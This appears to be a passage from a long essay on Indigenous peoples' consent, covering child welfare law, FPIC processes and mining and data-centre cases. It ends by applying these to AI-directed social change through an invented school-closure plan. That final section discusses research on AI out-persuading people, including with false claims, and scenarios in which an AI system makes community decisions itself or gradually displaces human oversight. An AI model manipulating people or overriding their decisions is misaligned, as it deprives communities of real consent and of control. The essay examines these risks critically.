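The clearest legal response to the old policies is in child welfare. The US Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978 gives tribal courts exclusive authority over most custody cases involving children who live on a reservation. For children who live elsewhere, a state court must usually transfer a foster care case to the tribal court if the tribe asks, unless there is good cause not to or a parent objects.

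A state court that keeps the case must follow stricter rules than usual. It cannot place a child in foster care or end a parent's rights unless someone has made active efforts to keep the family together. Ending those rights also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that staying with the parent would probably cause the child serious harm. In adoptions, the court must give preference first to the child's extended family, then to other members of the tribe, then to other Indian families, unless there is good cause to depart from that order.

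The Act also requires a parent to consent to an adoption before a judge, who must certify that the parent understood the terms. Consent given within ten days of the birth is invalid, and a parent can withdraw consent at any time before the adoption is final. The father whom the Kuper Island principal turned away in 1904 wanted a similar right to withdraw consent.

Under the US Indian Child Welfare Act, a parent's consent to an adoption may not be enough. In 1985 a couple from the Mississippi Choctaw reservation travelled about 200 miles to have twins, so that a non-Indian family could adopt them. Four years later, in *Mississippi Band of Choctaw Indians v. Holyfield*, the US Supreme Court ruled that the adoption belonged in the tribal court, because the tribe had an interest in the children that the parents could not give away. The parents and a state court therefore could not decide the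 adoption without the tribe, though the tribal court eventually let the adoptive mother keep the twins.

Texas and some families later challenged the Act. The families included Chad and Jennifer Brackeen, a non-Indian couple who wanted to adopt a Navajo boy. In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the Act by seven votes to two. It ruled that Congress had the power to pass the Act and could require state courts to apply it. The Court did not decide whether the placement preferences discriminate by race, because it held that none of the challengers had legal standing to raise the issue.

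In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that the Indian Child Welfare Act can make courts put a tribe's interest in keeping its members ahead of what is best for a particular child. The objection is serious because a baby who has bonded with foster parents has an interest in staying with them, whatever her tribe. The usual answer is that judges' ideas of what was best for Indian children had led to many children being needlessly removed from their families. Courts can also depart from the Act's placement preferences for good cause, so the disagreement is partly about how readily they should.

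The ruling protected tribes, but its reasoning doesn't give them a right to refuse federal policies. The majority said that Congress's power over Indian affairs overrides both state and tribal authority. Congress had used the same power to impose allotment. An 1867 treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche required three-quarters of their adult men to sign before the government could take any more of their reservation. Congress opened the land to settlers in 1900, although the tribes said there weren't enough valid signatures. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break the treaty and presumed that it had acted in good faith.

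The Court had abandoned that presumption by 1980, when it ruled that the Sioux were owed compensation for the Black Hills, which the government had taken in breach of another treaty that required consent. The Sioux refused the award, which came to more than $100 million with interest, because they wanted the land. Under US law, Congress can sometimes take a tribe's property without its consent, though it may have to pay compensation.

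Canada's equivalent law took effect in 2020. Under it, Indigenous peoples can pass their own child welfare laws, which have the force of federal law and can override provincial ones. The law also sets national standards that bar officials from removing a child solely because of poverty or poor housing. This rule would have prevented some of the Australian removals in which courts treated poverty as neglect. When placing a child, officials must first consider a parent or another relative, and then an adult from the child's own people.

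Quebec challenged the law, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in the 2024 ruling. Parliament had affirmed that Indigenous peoples have an inherent right to govern child welfare. The Court held that this affirmation binds the federal government, but did not decide whether the constitution itself protects the right. Canada's charter of rights still limits Indigenous authority, and a provision of an Indigenous law cannot be applied if doing so would be contrary to the child's best interests.

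Both countries still override parents or communities for a child's own good, but they have changed who usually makes the first decision and how strong the reasons for overruling it must be. Each statute also depends on a national legislature that could, at least in principle, repeal or amend it.

### A people's own good and other people's needs

Suppose the government's only reason for overruling the community about the road is that its members will live longer if they can reach a hospital. The declaration gives little support for this. Article 46 allows limits on the declaration's rights to protect other people's rights and meet the needs of a democratic society, but it does not mention an adult community's own benefit. The government could argue that any democratic society must provide access to health care, but the community already has a right to that care, which it can use or decline.

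If the road would also give a town of 10,000 people their only reliable route to hospital, the government could cite the rights of others to justify building it. On most readings of FPIC, including the Expert Mechanism's, the community's refusal might then not be final. The government would still have to show that no other route would work and that the harm to the hunting ground was proportionate.

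In most cases, the law treats self-determination as a strong claim, but one that a sufficiently important public purpose can outweigh. It comes closest to an absolute rule on forced assimilation, relocation and the removal of children to another group, where the declaration either forbids the act or requires consent outright. The law gives almost no independent weight to the argument that overruling a people will make it better off, which was the main public justification for the schools and for allotment.

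Canadian law is less strict. A government has to justify its objective from the Indigenous group's perspective as well as the wider public's, so it could argue that a mine would bring the group jobs. That argument might help it overrule a group that had considered the jobs and turned them down. Economic development is an acceptable objective, so a minister who wants to act for a people's own good can usually cite a public purpose as well.

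None of this proves that the moral claim about consent is correct. Governments negotiated the declaration and had an interest in keeping some power to override a refusal. Their courts also decide whether the reasons for an override are good enough, an arrangement Dale Turner objects to. The Expert Mechanism suggests that Indigenous peoples' own institutions could review such decisions too, but a state that has overridden a people's refusal has little reason to accept a ruling from that people's institutions.

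## Field studies of how consent is sought, given and refused

A court that reviews a consent process mostly sees minutes, maps and signatures. These records may omit facts that determine how far the signatures show real consent, such as who called the meeting and what would have happened if everyone had refused. Researchers, UN bodies and Indigenous organisations have described these circumstances in many places. Their accounts explain fairly well how consent processes go wrong, but they don't establish how often this happens.

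### A consent process from start to finish

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights gives some of the most detailed official instructions on seeking consent in *Orientações sobre o direito dos povos indígenas ao consentimento* (2026), a Portuguese version of its guidance for states and companies. Some Indigenous peoples have also written their own protocols for how outsiders should ask for their consent. The Munduruku, who live along the Tapajós river in the Brazilian Amazon, adopted one in 2014, when the government was planning dams that would flood part of their territory.

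A company or ministry first has to find out whose rights the project might affect. The Working Group considers consent necessary if a project might affect a people's land, water, sacred places, health or livelihoods, even if the harm would come only after the project closes. People who live elsewhere may count too, if they use the land for part of the year or have spiritual ties to it. Nobody can consult peoples who live in voluntary isolation, so the Working Group treats their isolation as a refusal.

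The people then say who represents them. According to the Working Group, one of the main abuses is for a company to pick friendly leaders or deal only with bodies that the state created. The Munduruku protocol rules this out by requiring the government to consult villages along the whole river and by barring any Munduruku association from deciding for the rest. The Munduruku also want to talk to officials who have the power to decide, since an adviser can only promise to pass a message on.

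The Working Group wants women, young people, elders and other groups that often have no say to be included, through measures that the people itself defines. A company can't both include women and leave the measures to the people if the accepted authority is a council of men who refuse to hear from women. The Working Group recommends that Indigenous peoples make their own institutions more inclusive, but a company that made such reforms a condition of talks would be deciding who represents the people.

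Independent advice costs money that often only the company or the state has. The Working Group calls for enough funding for the people's own meetings and for experts they choose, without giving the funder any control. The Munduruku expect the government to pay for the advisers they invite. A company could also pay a fixed sum at the start into an account the people control, so that it couldn't cut off the money if the advice was unfavourable.

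Before they deliberate, the people need to know who owns and finances the project, where its boundaries are, what it might do to their water and forests, and what will happen when it closes. They should also hear about the alternatives, including not building it. Indigenous contributors told the Working Group that many communities receive technical documents and a list of benefits but little about the risks, often after the government has approved the project. Some people may be unable to read even a translated report, so the company may have to explain the project in person or on the radio.

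The people then decide without the company or the state present. They choose the place and the timetable, and police and soldiers stay away unless the people ask for protection. Consent doesn't have to be unanimous. The Munduruku discuss a proposal in a general assembly until they agree, and the majority decides only if they can't agree.

According to the Working Group, many customary systems give extra consideration to the people who would suffer most, even if they are a minority. This has an advantage over a simple vote, in which 900 people who want a road could outvote the 100 who would lose their homes to it.

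A people can also attach conditions, ask for more time, propose changes or suspend the talks until the state has settled a land claim. The Working Group counts declining to take part as a refusal. The written record should show who took part, what information they had, how they decided and on what conditions. Contributors to the guidance often complained of forged attendance lists, so an independent party needs to be able to check the record. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, wants Indigenous peoples to help design the procedure for checking.

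Finally, the agreement should set out when the people can withdraw their consent. The Working Group wants them to be able to reconsider if the company breaks its promises, the project changes or new information about its effects emerges. It is less clear whether a people could close a mine in its tenth year only because it had changed its mind. Investors would hesitate to build anything if it could, but if the people could never withdraw, the company would have less reason to keep its promises after signing. Agreeing beforehand on the grounds for withdrawal seems a sensible compromise.

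A refusal applies to a particular proposal and isn't necessarily permanent. A company may come back with a better proposal, but the people's wishes should determine whether and how soon it does. The Working Group does not let a state override a refusal on grounds of proportionality, though the Expert Mechanism sometimes would.

In 2016 Brazil's environmental agency shelved the licence application for the largest of the Tapajós dams. The decision did little to test the Munduruku protocol, because the government had not held the consultation the Munduruku asked for. The agency also had other objections, including gaps in the dam's environmental study.

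### A refusal in the Niyamgiri hills

The mining company Vedanta wanted to mine bauxite in the Niyamgiri hills in the Indian state of Odisha. The Dongria Kondh, who live there, regard the hills as the home of their god, Niyam Raja. Vedanta built a refinery at the foot of the hills before anyone formally asked the villages for a decision.

In April 2013 India's Supreme Court ordered village assemblies to consider whether the mine would violate their religious and community rights, and required the environment ministry to take their answers into account. Odisha's government, which supported the mine, chose 12 villages out of more than a hundred, and opponents complained that this excluded most of the affected people. A judge observed each meeting, and all 12 assemblies rejected the mine that summer. The ministry refused permission in January 2014, and in 2016 the Supreme Court turned down the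 state's attempt to reopen the matter.

The villagers' answer had an effect because a court had ordered the meetings and a ministry outside Odisha made the final decision. If the state government had been free to organise the meetings and interpret the results, the 12 refusals might have had much less influence. The ministry had also already rejected the mine in 2010, so it may not have needed much persuading.

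This case does not show whether the Dongria Kondh would have been better off with the mine, where some of them might have found work. The assemblies had to decide what the hills meant to them, which an outsider's estimate of the wages would not have answered.

### A bargain at Voisey's Bay

In 1993 prospectors found a large nickel deposit at Voisey's Bay in Labrador, on land that both the Innu and the Labrador Inuit claimed. Neither group had settled its claim, but both could cause expensive delays. In 1997 they protested at the site and went to court. An appeal court halted work on a road and an airstrip until an environmental assessment had covered both.

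In 1999, the assessment panel recommended that both peoples have agreements in place before the mine went ahead, and that the company, Inco, mine more slowly so that the jobs would last longer. Members of each group approved an agreement with Inco in 2002, and production began in 2005.

The agreements provided for payments, jobs, business contracts and a role in monitoring the environment. The Inuit, who travel over the sea ice, also secured limits on winter shipping. These were substantial gains, and a company that needed only a government permit would have had less reason to offer them.

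The agreements' financial terms are confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether they are fair and for other communities to learn from them. The Working Group wants companies to publish such agreements if the people consent.

A vote for an agreement is also hard to interpret. A woman who expected the mine to open regardless had good reason to vote yes even if she would have preferred no mine, because her people would have lost the payments if the agreement had been rejected. The Innu and Inuit were in a stronger position than most, since they had already shown they could stop construction for a time.

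### Certified consent in the Philippines

A 1997 Philippine law requires a community's consent to projects on its ancestral land, and a government body, the National Commission on Indigenous Peoples, certifies that the community has given it. The certificate should protect the community, but it also gives a company a reason to look for somebody who will sign on the community's behalf.

TVI, a mining company with a Canadian parent, wanted to mine gold on Mount Canatuan in Mindanao, a mountain that the Subanon people consider sacred. In 2007 Subanon leaders complained to the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination. They said that the Philippines' National Commission on Indigenous Peoples had accepted the consent of a council of elders that their traditional authorities did not recognise. A traditional Subanon court had ruled against the council, but the company went ahead and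 dug an open pit on the mountain. In 2011 it acknowledged before Subanon leaders that it had done wrong and took part in a ritual to cleanse the mountain.

The commission approved new consent rules in May 2026, some of which would make this easier by giving communities less time to decide. Human Rights Watch's *Philippines* (2026) compares them with the 2012 rules, which set no strict deadline for a community to hold its assembly and then allowed it up to two months to reach a consensus. Under the new rules, a community would have to hold the assembly within 10 days of notification and reach a consensus in 30 days for a large project, or 4 days and 7 days for a small one.

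A deadline can be fair, since without one a company could keep calling meetings until its opponents gave up. But the community could prevent that by setting its own deadline, and here the government has set it. The SIRGE Coalition's *What is Free, Prior and Informed Consent?* counts consent as free only if outsiders don't impose the timetable. Ten days may be too short to bring people in from distant villages, let alone to find a geologist.

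Another change could let companies avoid seeking consent at all. A company that wants to work near ancestral land needs a certificate that its site does not overlap with the land. The commission previously had to inspect the site before issuing one, but under the new rules it could rely on documents showing existing property rights there. The Legal Rights and Natural Resources Center, a Philippine organisation, warned that a company could start mining based on such a claim before the community had proved its own. The new rules also remove some of the ways a community can dispute a certificate.

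Human Rights Watch based these criticisms on the text of the rules and on interviews with opponents, so the criticisms are predictions about how the rules will work. Indigenous representatives also objected that the commission had not properly consulted them about the rules, even though the rules revise the procedure for obtaining consent.

### A people that the state does not recognise

A government can avoid seeking consent by maintaining that it has no Indigenous peoples. Indonesia voted for the UN declaration in 2007, but in 2012 it told the Human Rights Council that the declaration's concept of Indigenous peoples did not apply there, given the make-up of its population. Indonesian officials have often argued that almost all Indonesians are indigenous. On that view, a forest people facing a plantation has no special claim.

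In 2010 the Indonesian government launched a food and energy estate of more than a million hectares in Merauke, in southern Papua, where the Malind people live. The next year the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination wrote to the government about reports that the Malind had not given their free, prior and informed consent. Companies cleared forest for plantations anyway, and in 2024 the government began another very large food project in Merauke.

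Indonesian law recognises "customary law communities", and in 2013 the country's Constitutional Court ruled that their forests are not state forests. But a community generally needs its local government to recognise it first, and that government may want the plantation. *HRC62*, a summary by ISHR, a group that supports human rights defenders, reports that the Indonesian defender Monica Ndoen made a similar point about Asia at the Human Rights Council's mid-2026 session. She argued that without recognition, nothing would guarantee the right to consent.

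The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights says that a people keeps its rights even if the state denies its existence, and that a company should stay away unless the people consents. This is right in principle, but a company that followed the advice might lose its concession to a rival that didn't.

A government can respect a refusal without accepting the word "Indigenous." India has also described its whole population as indigenous, yet the Dongria Kondh could rely on a forest rights law. The Malind lacked a legal procedure that would give their refusal effect, whatever the state called them.

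### Signs of false consent

These and other cases have some failures in common, and an outsider can look for signs of them.

| Failure | What an outsider can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asking after the decision | Whether permits, purchases or construction came before the first meeting | Vedanta's refinery below the Niyamgiri hills |
| A rival council | Who created it, and whether the people's existing authorities accept it | The council of elders at Mount Canatuan |
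| Payment for signatures | Money or gifts that came before the decision or went only to supporters | Complaints to the Working Group from several regions |
| Withheld information | Whether people knew the risks and the project's real owners | An alleged forest deal in Sabah, Malaysia |
| No real option to refuse | What the authorities had said they would do after a no | The Ranger uranium mine in Australia |

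Human rights experts writing for the United Nations (2023) described allegations that an agreement in Sabah gave a Singapore company monopoly rights over two million hectares of forest in the ancestral territories of Indigenous peoples, without their consent. A company registered in the British Virgin Islands reportedly had ultimate control of the Singapore company. If so, even people who learned of the agreement would have had trouble finding out who stood to profit.

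The Ranger mine shows that a consent law can exempt a project that people want to stop. Australia's 1976 law for the Northern Territory gave traditional owners a right to refuse, but exempted Ranger from it. A government inquiry acknowledged in 1977 that the traditional owners opposed the mine but concluded that "their opposition should not be allowed to prevail". The Northern Land Council, which represents Aboriginal landowners, signed an agreement for the mine in 1978, when it could negotiate only the terms.

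The Mirarr, the traditional owners, gained more control over a second uranium deposit nearby, at Jabiluka. After years of protest, the company promised in 2005 not to mine it without their consent.

None of these signs is conclusive. A community may need money to attend a meeting, and paying an elder for a lost week of fishing isn't bribery. A people may also create a new council itself to replace leaders who ignored its women.

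Sometimes elected and hereditary leaders both have a serious claim to speak for a people. All 20 elected First Nation councils along the route of the Coastal GasLink pipeline in British Columbia signed agreements with the company. The hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en opposed the pipeline, arguing that elected councils have authority over reserves but not over the wider territory. The elected councils owe their form to Canadian law, but they existed independently of the company. Police removed protesters, and the company finished the pipeline in 2023. No checklist could have determined who spoke for the Wet'suwet'en, a question that only they could legitimately settle.

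The Working Group offers a stricter test, with 13 questions on subjects including early contact, independent advice and freedom from intimidation. If the answer to any of them is no, it thinks the Indigenous people concerned probably haven't given valid consent. Few real agreements would clearly pass. The list is probably more useful for finding what needs fixing in an agreement than for deciding whether the agreement is valid.

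The Canatuan case is good evidence of how a company gets a signature from people who lack the authority to give it, and the Niyamgiri case of what made a refusal effective. Like the testimony about the schools, such cases are poor evidence of how common either outcome is. A community that quietly agrees to a sensible project has little reason to write to the UN, but a people that officials have frightened into silence may not complain either. So we can't be sure whether published cases make consent look worse or better than it usually is.

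The Working Group held more than 40 consultations and took contributions from over 100 governments, companies, Indigenous organisations and others. It describes forged attendance lists as common based on what many of these participants reported, not on a measured rate. Researchers could estimate the rate by taking a random sample of the certificates that the Philippine commission has issued and sending independent teams to ask each community what happened. They would also have to look for projects that ended before a certificate was issued, because the sample would miss communities that refused at the first meeting.

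### Consent for data and language records

Indigenous peoples increasingly apply the same ideas to information. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, in the draft study *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), defines Indigenous data as any information or knowledge that comes from Indigenous peoples, is about them or may affect them. This includes a recording of a grandmother's story, a blood sample and a census table. Taken literally, it also includes a national weather forecast, and nobody could seek consent for all such information. The Expert Mechanism accepts that the same rights can't apply to all types of data, and distinguishes information explicitly about Indigenous peoples from information that affects them indirectly.

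Many of the complaints are about things other than AI, such as research and censuses. Some Inuit in Greenland are tired of researchers who keep studying them without any visible improvement in their communities. In Colombia, Indigenous peoples distrusted the way officials and others used census information, and asked for a right to consent to its collection. In Cameroon, by contrast, the problem is a lack of data. The 2005 census, the most recent when the Expert Mechanism wrote, has no published results by ethnic group, and many Indigenous children born in the forest have no birth certificate.

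Norway recognises the Sami as an Indigenous people but doesn't break its official statistics down by ethnicity, partly because such data were misused in the past. A people can be harmed by being counted or by being left out, which is an argument for letting the people decide whether to be counted. The Indigenous Navigator, a set of tools for communities that want to monitor their own rights, lets each community choose whether to publish its results. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance has drawn up the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics).

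The consent requirement is harder to apply to AI training data than to a mine. A developer can copy recordings from the internet without anyone in the community noticing, so the community may have no chance to refuse. One person can post a song that her people regard as belonging to all of them. Withdrawing consent later may achieve little, because a developer can delete the recording but can't easily remove what a finished model has learned from it.

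In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud so that it could build speech recognition software for their language. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours in ten days. The broadcaster kept control of the recordings and declined an American company's offer to pay for Māori speech data.

OpenAI took the more usual approach with Whisper, a speech recognition system released in 2022, and trained it on audio from the internet, including more than 1,000 hours labelled as Māori. People at Te Hiku objected that they did not know where the audio had come from or who had agreed to its use. Whisper may still be useful to people learning Māori. But Te Hiku had already shown that a developer could get enough recordings to build something by asking Māori speakers, which makes it harder to argue that seeking permission was impractical.

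### Data centres

Delegates at the UN Expert Mechanism's meeting in July 2026 were as concerned about AI data centres as about the data, according to Mongabay, an environmental news outlet. A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as 100,000 households, and many are in places short of water. Aluki Kotierk, an Inuk from Canada who chairs the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, told the meeting that developers often take the energy, water and minerals from Indigenous land without meaningful participation or consent. Maren Storslett, a member of the Sami Parliament in Norway, wanted the Sami included in discussions about limits.

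In the most direct complaint about consent, the Anacé people of Brazil asked federal authorities in 2025 to cancel a $10 billion data centre for TikTok on their land. They argued that nobody had respected their right to consultation and that officials had dismissed their worries about water. The complaint had made no progress by the time of the meeting. Roberto Anacé, a community leader, said the project had already divided relatives and caused fights. If he is right, the project caused harm before the data centre had used any water. TikTok did not respond to Mongabay's questions.

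In 2024, a Chilean tribunal suspended a Google data centre after protests by Indigenous peoples and other residents. The protesters succeeded, but the tribunal based its decision on the inadequate environmental assessment and did not rule on consent.

Some American tribes, including the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians, have passed moratoriums on data centres before a developer could ask for their consent. At the meeting, Rochelle Diver, of the Fond du Lac Band of Lake Superior Ojibwe, called for wider support for a moratorium. The UN Working Group would treat a decision like this as a refusal in advance and tell companies not to open consultations. The tribes have governments that can make law for their own land, which the Anacé don't have in the same form.

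Other nations want to build data centres. In Alberta, the Woodland Cree First Nation has announced plans for a 650-megawatt centre that would draw its power from an idle power plant, and holds 51 per cent of the project. A majority owner has much more control than a community that only receives compensation, but it also carries more of the risk if customers don't come. The project is still a plan, so there are no benefits to measure yet. It is also unclear from the announcement how the nation's members made the decision or what their neighbours think of it.

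In New Zealand, leaders from 85 tribal nations meet quarterly through Te Kāhui Raraunga, which has drafted Māori frameworks for governing data and AI. The organisation also informs tribal leaders about what large data centres do and what to consider before signing an agreement. Erena Mikaere, who leads its digital programme, said the promised economic development could turn out very differently. Such advice doesn't depend on a developer's funding, and leaders can receive it before a developer approaches them.

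Julia Aka Wille, an Inuk from Greenland, thought AI could help teach and preserve languages like hers. Greenland has no data centres, she said, but those elsewhere add to the warming that melts its ice. Her complaint is hard to fit into a consent process, which starts by identifying whose rights a project might affect. If every people harmed by climate change had to approve every data centre, nobody could build one. Aka Wille did not ask for that, but hoped that Indigenous peoples from around the world would work together to ensure AI is used responsibly.

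## What the cases imply for social change directed by AI

The Indigenous delegates who object to data centres mostly worry about what developers take to build AI. Once AI exists, people could also use it for something closer to what the schools and allotment attempted. AI-directed social change is deliberate change to a society's institutions or way of life that AI systems, or the people who control them, mainly choose or steer. Anyone who cites the historical cases against such change is arguing by analogy.

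1. Officials who imposed schools and allotment on Indigenous peoples for their own good would have wronged them even if the policies had worked.
2. Imposing AI-directed change on a community for its own good would be similar in the ways that matter.
3. So it would wrong the community, even if it worked.

The first premise depends on the argument from standing, that being able to benefit people doesn't give anyone authority over them. Someone who rejects that argument for human rulers has no reason to accept it for machines. The second premise depends on who makes the decision.

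A more modest argument, which needs no claim about authority, is that we should be wary of confident experts now because earlier ones misjudged what was good for Indigenous peoples for more than a century. This applies only partly to AI, because the officials in these cases were human and usually expected their own government to gain, and an AI system might forecast much better than they did. But the people who build and commission AI systems also have something to gain.

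### Three versions of a school plan

In an invented town of 30,000 people with six secondary schools, an AI system proposes closing the four smallest and sending every pupil to one of two large technical schools. One of the four teaches partly in a minority language that families in its neighbourhood speak at home, and those classes would end. The system forecasts that the share of former pupils with a job at age 25 will rise from 72 to 80 per cent.

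In the first version, the elected council commissions the plan and votes on it. The system only advises, and parents who dislike the result can vote the councillors out. This looks like an ordinary school closure, which governments often carry out over parents' objections. The analogy with the residential schools is weak here, but it gets stronger if the families who speak the minority language always lose the vote or belong to a people that never accepted the council's authority.

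*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) criticises New Zealand's government for aiming predictive child welfare algorithms first at Māori, who had long experienced institutional racism. In 2015 a minister stopped a planned trial of the best-known model, which was meant to score children's risk of abuse, so it never came into routine use. But the example is uncomfortably close to the old removals of Indigenous children, in which officials decided which families looked neglectful.

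In the second version, a company gives every pupil a free AI tutor that steers them towards technical courses. As families sign up, the small schools lose pupils and then funding, until they close. Each family agreed to a tutor, but the town never agreed to lose four schools. If the company planned the closures and kept quiet about them, it deceived the families. If it just offered a better product, it is more like a supermarket that puts village shops out of business. The closures can still be a real loss, but the company hasn't overruled anyone.

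In the third version, the schools close because the system itself decides to close them. This version is the closest to the benevolent ruler that philosophers imagine. A town could perhaps give the system this power, as it might give a hospital board power over wards, as long as the town could take it back.

The first version can turn into the third without anyone announcing it. If councillors approve every recommendation because their staff can't check any of them, the system is making the decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to push organisations this way, because a company that insists on strict human oversight will lose business to one that gives it up. Their example is about companies, but a town losing employers to its neighbours could feel similar pressure.

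### Asking the town for consent

The UN declaration protects Indigenous peoples, and an ordinary council doesn't need a town's free, prior and informed consent to close a school. The standard is still useful for social change directed by AI because it was designed for seeking consent from a community as a whole.

**Free.** Parents aren't free to refuse if the council threatens to punish them for voting no by cutting the small schools' budgets. The standard also rules out manipulation, which is harder to recognise when the AI system that drew up the plan can talk to every parent in town.

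*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are compared with people. In the first three experiments, British participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. AI shifted their ratings by about 13 points more than a non-political chat did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters, including four world champions, and 4.7 for ordinary people. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for pay and competed for cash prizes.

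AI seems to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up.

Differences of this size could decide a vote on the school plan. Suppose 60 per cent of parents oppose the plan and half of them talk to the system. In the experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to AI. At that rate, support for the school plan would rise from 40 to about 54 per cent. Human persuaders converted between 24 and 34 per cent of opponents, which would raise support to between 47 and 50 per cent. Parents would probably be harder to persuade, because they care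 more about their child's school than paid volunteers care about a policy in a survey.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In a fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p, compared with a chat about something else. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

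A parent who changes her mind after hearing good reasons has not been coerced, and may be better informed. It is harder to judge the case of a parent who gives in to 37 claims she has no time to check. Telling her that she is talking to AI may not help much, since research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

To satisfy the "free" requirement, the council would have to promise the same funding whatever the answer, and bar the system that wrote the plan from campaigning. If it did allow AI campaigning, opponents would need an equally capable system from a different supplier, because a company can decide which positions its model will argue for. The council could also limit the speed and length of the system's messages, and leave a long gap between the campaign and the vote. The researchers didn't measure when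 the effect faded, so the study doesn't show how long the gap should be. A system that talked to parents every week might keep renewing the effect.

For consent to be **prior**, the council would have to seek it before signing contracts for the new schools, and ideally before anyone tells the system what to aim for. A system that had to keep the minority language alive, or keep every child within two miles of school, might have proposed a different plan. Parents who see the plan only after somebody has chosen employment as the goal are in a similar, though milder, position to that of tribes under the Dawes Act.

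Acting on an expected decision can also settle it before the vote. Kulveit and colleagues describe how companies and workers who expect machines to take over a task stop investing in the human skills it needs, which makes the machines more necessary. Similarly, if the council stops repairing the small schools' roofs and replacing teachers who leave while parents are still deliberating, closure will look more sensible every month. So the council would have to maintain all six schools properly until the town had decided.

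For their consent to be **informed**, parents need to know what the 80 per cent forecast is being compared with. If spending the same money on the existing schools would raise employment to 78 per cent, the plan adds only two percentage points. They also need to know how uncertain the forecast is, who profits from the new schools and what the forecast leaves out, such as longer bus journeys and the end of the minority-language classes.

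They don't necessarily need to understand how the system works. Patients take some drugs because trials have shown that they help, even though nobody fully understands how they work. A published record of the system's forecasts for other towns, including the bad forecasts, could provide similar evidence. An independent expert who is allowed to run the system on different assumptions could also provide it. If no town has tried anything like the plan, no such record exists, and the council could start with one school whose parents volunteer.

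Consent requires that someone can say yes or no for the town, under a rule that people accepted before they knew the result. A majority vote of all parents might be enough to merge two similar schools. It seems inadequate for ending the minority-language classes, because most voters would lose nothing, so the families who use those classes should have a separate vote. Thousands of individual agreements to use the company's tutor would not count as the town's consent, and neither would silence.

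Agreement to a trial at one school would not cover the other five. Parents would also need a way to withdraw their consent, for instance if employment had not improved after several years. Withdrawal would protect the language less than the buildings, because a council can reopen a school but may struggle to find anyone who can teach the language after a generation without classes.

### If the AI is competent and unselfish

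Suppose the forecast is right and the system has no interests of its own to serve. The argument from misjudgement then loses most of its force, but not all, because a system that predicts employment perfectly must still determine how many jobs would make up for the loss of a language. A good system would ask the families, but if it then makes the decision itself, it has consulted them without obtaining their consent.

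The argument from self-interest weakens only if both the AI system and the people who control it are unselfish, because an unselfish system that obeys a selfish mayor will still serve that mayor's interests effectively.

The argument from coercion, that some benefits lose value when people don't choose them, still applies to some of what a school provides. It gives the system a reason to ask parents first, but doesn't give it a reason to accept their refusal.

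The argument from standing still applies when AI directs social change. In Ypi's analogy, parents who force their daughter to marry a better second husband wrong her again. This would be true even if they had used excellent software to find him.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority might seem to justify deferring to the system. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that someone normally has legitimate authority over you if following their directions would help you do what you have good reason to do better than relying on your own judgement would. A driver in an unfamiliar city can defer to a navigation app on this basis. An AI system would seem to qualify too if it planned schools better than parents could.

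But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a husband is presumably one of them, unlike setting a bus timetable. The language in which a community raises its children seems much closer to the choice of a husband. A town might therefore reasonably let the system run the buses while keeping decisions about the language for itself. People will disagree about where many other decisions belong, including whether to merge the schools at all.

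In practice, nobody can assume that a system is competent and unselfish, and even one with an excellent record could make a new kind of mistake. If 1,000 towns each write their own school plan and one in five gets it badly wrong, about 200 towns suffer, but they can see from the others what went wrong. If all 1,000 instead follow one system that has a one in twenty chance of an error affecting every plan, the expected number of failures falls to 50. But if the error occurs, all 1,000 towns go wrong together and have no other town to compare themselves with.

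If towns had a right to refuse, some would use it, and planners could compare them with the towns that accepted. Consent would have this practical benefit even if forecasting improved greatly. But this doesn't show that consent is owed, because a planner could get the same comparison without asking any of the towns. The plan could be introduced in some towns later than others, as happened with income management in the Northern Territory.

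### Where the analogy breaks down

The invented town has not been conquered. It elects its council, its children will one day vote in those elections, and none of them will die of tuberculosis in a dormitory. A parent there who loses a vote on school closures is far better off than a Cree father was in 1920, and treating the two cases as equal would insult that father.

One reply is that the wrong never depended on conquest. In Valentini's hypothetical case, Sweden takes over Canada peacefully, and many people still feel that Canadians have a complaint. This reply applies to outsiders who are not accountable to the community, but not to an elected council that uses AI as an adviser. Companies are more likely to be such outsiders. Mohamed and colleagues describe how Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data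 protection law was weaker there. No conquest was involved, but voters had no say in what the company tested on them.

The next problem is that nobody can consent on behalf of everyone. The Munduruku have an assembly that can give or refuse consent for them, but humanity has nothing similar. This hardly matters for a school plan, because the town can hold a vote, but it matters a great deal for a decision such as whether to build AI far more capable than people.

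If everyone had to consent, nobody could go ahead or impose a ban. A woman who hopes AI will find a cure for her disease has not agreed to wait. So we can't choose a default by consent alone. The most anyone can reasonably ask for is a fair procedure, such as votes in national parliaments and a treaty between governments, with extra protection for groups that stand to lose something the majority wouldn't miss. This is a lower standard than free, prior and informed consent, and calling it by the same name would be misleading.

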